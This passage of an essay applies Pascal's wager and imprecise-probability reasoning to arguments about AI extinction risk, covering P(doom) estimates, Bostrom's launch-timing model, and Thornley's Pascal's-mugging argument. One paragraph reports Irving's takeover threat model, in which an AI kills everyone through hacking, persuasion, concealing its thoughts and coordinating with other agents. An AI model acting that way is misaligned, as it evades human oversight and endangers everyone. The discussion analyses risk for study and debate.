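These are strong objections to the full range, but they don't justify a probability of one half. Rinard thinks a single number would be falsely precise, and suggests describing the right attitude to the mystery urn only loosely, as lying between 0.00001 and 0.99999. If the probability that God exists has a similar range, the net expectation of the three-lives bet could still be anywhere from almost −1 to almost +2.

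### Ranges that include zero

When the prize is infinite, it matters much more whether a person's range of probabilities includes 0. Hájek (2000), in *Objecting vaguely to Pascal's wager*, argues that an imprecise opinion can undermine the generalized-expectation argument, even though that argument doesn't depend on an exact probability. At every point above 0, wagering has an infinite expectation. At 0 the prize drops out, since zero times infinity counts as zero, leaving only the value of each kind of life in a godless world. If a religious life is the worse of the two, not wagering has the higher expectation at that point. A person whose range includes 0 therefore gets no single answer, and reason does not require them to wager. Hájek compares the points in the range to the opinions of different people. Since Pascal has no argument against a person whose probability is exactly 0, he also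 has none against a zero within one person's range.

Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, accepts that a range of probabilities including 0 would defeat the wager, but argues that no rational person has such a range for a contingent proposition, one that could have been true or false. As Neiva explains, she requires a rational person to be more confident of any contingent claim than of a contradiction. Her reply works only if God's existence is contingent, but Hájek and Jackson note that philosophers of religion commonly think God exists necessarily or not at all.

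Duncan has an argument that avoids this difficulty. On the standard account of learning, a probability of 0 stays at 0 whatever happens. A person whose range starts at 0 could hear a booming voice from above and watch the sea part, with many other witnesses, and the bottom of the range would not move. Duncan, who is not a believer, calls this dogmatism. Neiva agrees, and thinks this is a better reason to exclude 0 than a general ban on zero probabilities for contingent claims, because learning that something is true means giving its denial a probability of 0. The charge seems fair against somebody who claims to have no evidence, but less clearly fair against a strict atheist who relies on an argument that the idea of an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being is contradictory.

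Excluding a probability of 0 does little to strengthen the case for the three-lives bet. If the probability can lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99, the net expectation still runs from −0.97 to +1.97. The bet is the better choice across the whole range only if the lower bound is above one third, and only evidence, not ignorance, can justify a bound that high.

The even-odds argument therefore applies to people who have looked at the evidence for and against God and found it fairly evenly balanced. Even if their estimate of the probability is quite vague, they have reason to take the bet for three lives. The argument gives a convinced atheist no such reason, and neither does Rota's version, which has a threshold of one half.

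## Even-odds reasoning in arguments about AI risk

Some arguments about advanced AI have the same form as Pascal's bet for three lives. They weigh a large gain or loss against a probability of disaster that nobody can measure. That probability is often called P(doom), a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Few of the writers mention Pascal, and most who do are thinking of his infinite prize rather than his even odds.

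### One half from total uncertainty

In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of fire or the printing press. He called extinction a "distant possibility", like every other imaginable future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge". Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome. He wrote that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, as with the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He argued that anyone who gives a different figure must have some evidence and should present it. Alexander doesn't mention Pascal, but his rule is the principle of indifference applied to a statement and its denial, and applying it to God's existence would also give a probability of one half.

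Alexander rejects another use of equal weights in the same post. In his example, a 100-mile-long alien starship is approaching Earth. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might do, only one of which is to kill everybody, and put the chance of that at 1%. A longer list would make the chance even smaller. Alexander objects that the scenarios are neither equally specific nor equally likely, so counting them doesn't establish how likely any one of them is.

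Alexander's own rule is open to this objection, because a specific claim and its denial are no better balanced than a list of a hundred scenarios. The rule also gives inconsistent probabilities when applied to several competing claims. Suppose someone has no idea whether the aliens have come mainly to kill, to study or to trade. Only one can be the main purpose, but the rule assigns 50% to each, for a total of 150%. The bloxor example avoids this problem only because nobody knows what else a bloxor might be. People understand the claim "AI will cause human extinction" and can name outcomes that exclude it. Alexander himself put the risk at 33% after long thought. His rule is more useful as a challenge to people who plead ignorance and then act as if the risk were close to zero.

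In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends asking for more than one number. He imagines a six-sided die with three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a 1/3 probability of rolling a star. Only one of the six faces certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Up to four faces could have one, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6.

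Lohn records such a state as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it will not, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates probability as C/(C + N).

| State of evidence | Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The half-seen die | [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
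| A coin known to be fair | [0.5, 0.5, 0] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No evidence at all | [0, 0, 1] | 0 | 1 | 0/0, undefined |

Alexander's rule treats a person in the bottom row like a person in the middle one. Lohn notes that a Bayesian would in effect start from 0.5 when ignorant, which fills the empty cell, but only by assumption. A trace of evidence hardly helps, since the triplet [0.001, 0.001, 0.998] gives a probability of 0.5 and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives 0.25, although both describe almost complete ignorance.

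The triplets could also explain some of the disagreement about AI. Lohn cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001. Both groups could have a Belief of 0.0005, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] for the concerned group and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] for the skeptics. They would agree on the evidence for catastrophe and differ only on the evidence against it. Lohn doesn't say that they do, since nobody asked them. He wants policymakers to ask experts how strong the evidence is on each side, though he accepts that the answers would still be guesses about something nobody can measure. Like a range of probabilities, a triplet doesn't by itself determine which action to choose.

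In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He doesn't claim the number is precise, and says it reflects basic debates that remain unresolved. He also has some evidence for it, with reasons on both sides. According to the news summary *Media Monitor* (2026), he argues that an AI could kill everyone with four skills: hacking, persuasion, concealing its thoughts and coordinating with other agents. AI companies already train for very similar skills. On the other side, he told Tom Reed of the 80,000 Hours Podcast that the companies' safety plans might work, though nobody has a strong argument that they will.

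Irving is therefore closer to a person with roughly balanced evidence than to one with none. But these reasons don't favour 50% over 20%, and other informed people give very different answers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who calls all such numbers wild guesses. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) only that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more would be guessing. That is enough for an argument from infinite loss, but with finite stakes a person needs at least a rough range, and how rough it can be depends on the size of the prize.

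### Forty years against 1,400

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a calculation in which nearly all of these estimates lead to the same choice. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and life expectancy rises to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, which has probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy when

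(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97.

The inputs are rough, but changing them barely moves the threshold. Bostrom gets 40 remaining years by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73. This is slightly low, because people who have already reached 30 can expect to live past 73, but with 45 years left the threshold would still be about 97%. He bases the other figure on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. If that rate never rose with age, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,430 years, which he rounds down. His range for the rate, 0.05% to 0.08%, gives life expectancies of 2,000 to 1,250 years and thresholds of 98% to 97%.

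Dividing both sides of the inequality by 40 turns it into Pascal's:

(1 − x) × 35 > 1.

The stake is one remaining lifetime, the prize is 35 such lifetimes, and the chance of winning is 1 − x. Pascal's break-even probability for a prize of W lives is 1/W, which here is 1/35, or about 3%. This is equivalent to Bostrom's threshold of a 97% chance of losing.

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Lives to be won | Highest acceptable risk | Expected years at even odds |
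|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1.5 | 33% | 30 |
| 80 years | 2 | 50% | 40 |
| 120 years | 3 | 67% | 60 |
| 1,400 years | 35 | 97% | 700 |

At even odds, launching gives an expected 700 years of life, compared with 40 without launching. Bostrom also considers a case in which AI adds only 20 years to life, and launching would then give an expected 30.

Bostrom's argument resembles Pascal's in structure, though he doesn't cite Pascal and sets theology aside as "arcane", along with infinite ethics. He keeps every lifespan finite, noting that a person's expected lifespan might otherwise be infinite with or without AI. Yet he does describe Pascal's two-lives case, as a coin flip that doubles a person's remaining life on heads and kills them immediately on tails. Pascal thought a person could reasonably take that bet. Bostrom says few people would, and that they might refuse even with an extra year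 or $10,000 added to the prize.

To allow for this reluctance, Bostrom makes extra years worth less as a life gets longer. His typical setting, taken from health economics, makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. In the simple model, with each life expectancy treated as a fixed span, this raises the break-even prize at even odds from 2 lives to about 2.55. Three lives are still enough, and the highest acceptable risk for a prize of 35 lives falls only to 93%. A firm upper limit on the value of a long life would make much more difference. Bostrom considers the view that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more. He rejects it because he thinks old age seems unappealing mainly due to illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Someone who still holds the view would gain little from the extra centuries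 and would have to justify the bet by how much better life would be.

Irving's estimate of 50% is far below the threshold, but he can consistently want to pause AI development now because the simple model leaves out waiting. Pascal's unbeliever has to bet one way or the other, but an AI developer may be able to delay while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom's next model includes this option. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best delay under his formula is nearly nine years, by which time the risk is about 32%. Life expectancy is then about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is better. At even odds, launching now therefore gives a higher life expectancy than never launching, but waiting may give a higher one than either.

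Some people deny that waiting is a real option. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would scare off investors and probably bring progress close to a halt. That would make the choice nearly as forced as Pascal's. But Pascal's opponent has to bet because he is going to die, whereas this argument depends on a forecast about markets.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, and that it counts only the interests of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström argues that this disclaimer is not enough. He objects that the models leave out future generations and the question of consent, and take too little account of what people actually want. In his view, at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. The point about consent separates this bet from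 Pascal's, in which the bettor stakes only his own life, whereas a company that launches superintelligence also stakes the lives of everyone who would have refused.

The omission of future generations can reverse the result at even odds. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life, and expects humanity to survive without superintelligence. The condition for launching becomes

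(1 − x) × (1,400 + F) > 40 + F,

x < 1,360 / (1,400 + F).

The highest acceptable risk is exactly one half when F is 1,320 years and about 9% when F is ten times as large. Bostrom leaves this wider perspective for later work, and the 97% threshold is not a guide for anyone who cares much about what happens after their own death.

### The size of the risk and the difference an action makes

Leben's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020) cites Pascal but follows the generalized-expectation argument. Leben reasons that human extinction would be an infinite loss, so any plausible chance of it outweighs every finite benefit of AI. He adds the requirement of plausibility to Pascal's argument, which lets him ignore the chemist Otto Rössler's fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Once a risk counts as plausible, it makes no difference whether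 its probability is 1% or 50%.

Leben then adds a second catastrophe, in which humanity dies out because it never built the AI that could have saved it. If both catastrophes are plausible, he says, the infinite losses cancel out, leaving only the finite benefits, which favour building AI. This step doesn't work, because both choices have an expectation of minus infinity and a finite benefit can't break the tie. If an infinite loss counts for less when it is less likely, as it does with surreal numbers, the losses cancel only when the two catastrophes are equally probable. Otherwise the better choice depends on which catastrophe is more probable, so a person has to estimate both probabilities.

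Thing of Things' *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* rejects the comparison with Pascal altogether. Its author complains that people dismiss AI risk as if it depended on one chance in a sextillion, when those who work on AI safety give figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%. The author's own tentative figure is 1%, and people deal with 1% chances all the time. This is a convincing answer to someone who thinks extinction is too unlikely to bother about, but it doesn't show that any particular person can do much about the risk.

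In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) distinguishes the probability of a disaster from the probability that a given sacrifice would prevent it. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which someone demands a small sacrifice in return for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. In Thornley's story, God will toss a fair coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or to hell on tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but he points out that the 50% risk of hell is not tiny.

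Let q be the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. Without payment, the chance of heaven is 1/2. With payment it is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 1/2 = 1/2 + q/2.

The expected value of paying is the change in probability, q/2, multiplied by the difference between heaven and hell for everyone. The 50% baseline only limits how large that change could be. If q is one in N, for some absurdly large N, and the coin decides the fate of 10N people, paying saves five people from hell in expectation. Someone who follows the expectation rule would therefore hand over the wallet. Thornley expects most people to refuse, and learning that the baseline risk is high gives them no reason to change their minds.

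Pascal's bet differs from a gift to AI safety research because wagering secures the prize whenever God exists. In his table, wagering raises a person's chance of salvation from zero to p, the probability that God exists, which is one half at even odds. A gift that removes a fraction a of the risk from AI lowers P(doom) by only a × P(doom), and a may be minute, so the reduction may be minute even if P(doom) is 50%.

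The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. With about 8.2 billion people alive, this is right if he means a tenth of a percentage point, whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 10% to 9.9%. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the number saved depends on the initial risk, and at 50% it is about four million.

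A natural reply to the mugging worry is that Gowers is describing a joint effort, in which small contributions add up. If a thousand mathematicians contributed equally to his tenth of a percentage point, each would lower the risk by one in a million and save about 8,200 lives in expectation. If they all declined to take part because one in a million sounds negligible, they would lose the whole benefit. Thornley also thinks that an individual's chance of making a difference is far higher than in the stranger's case, since most people are a few acquaintances away from a political leader or the head of an AI company.

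This reply depends on the contributions having separate chances of success. A thousand people who pay the same lying stranger achieve no more than one person who does. Research results and votes can add up in a way that those payments cannot, but a thousand projects that all rely on one improbable assumption are much more like the payments. Safety work can also backfire, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner, so the relevant figure is the chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the chance of causing one.

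The baseline risk matters more when a government is deciding, because a government might remove a large share of it. According to Gowers, even Jacob Tsimerman, who founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, expects that an international treaty slowing AI development would achieve far more than mathematicians can. A treaty that halved a 50% risk would lower the chance of extinction by 25 percentage points, while one that halved a 1% risk would lower it by half a point. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a half-point reduction would still save 41 million lives in expectation.
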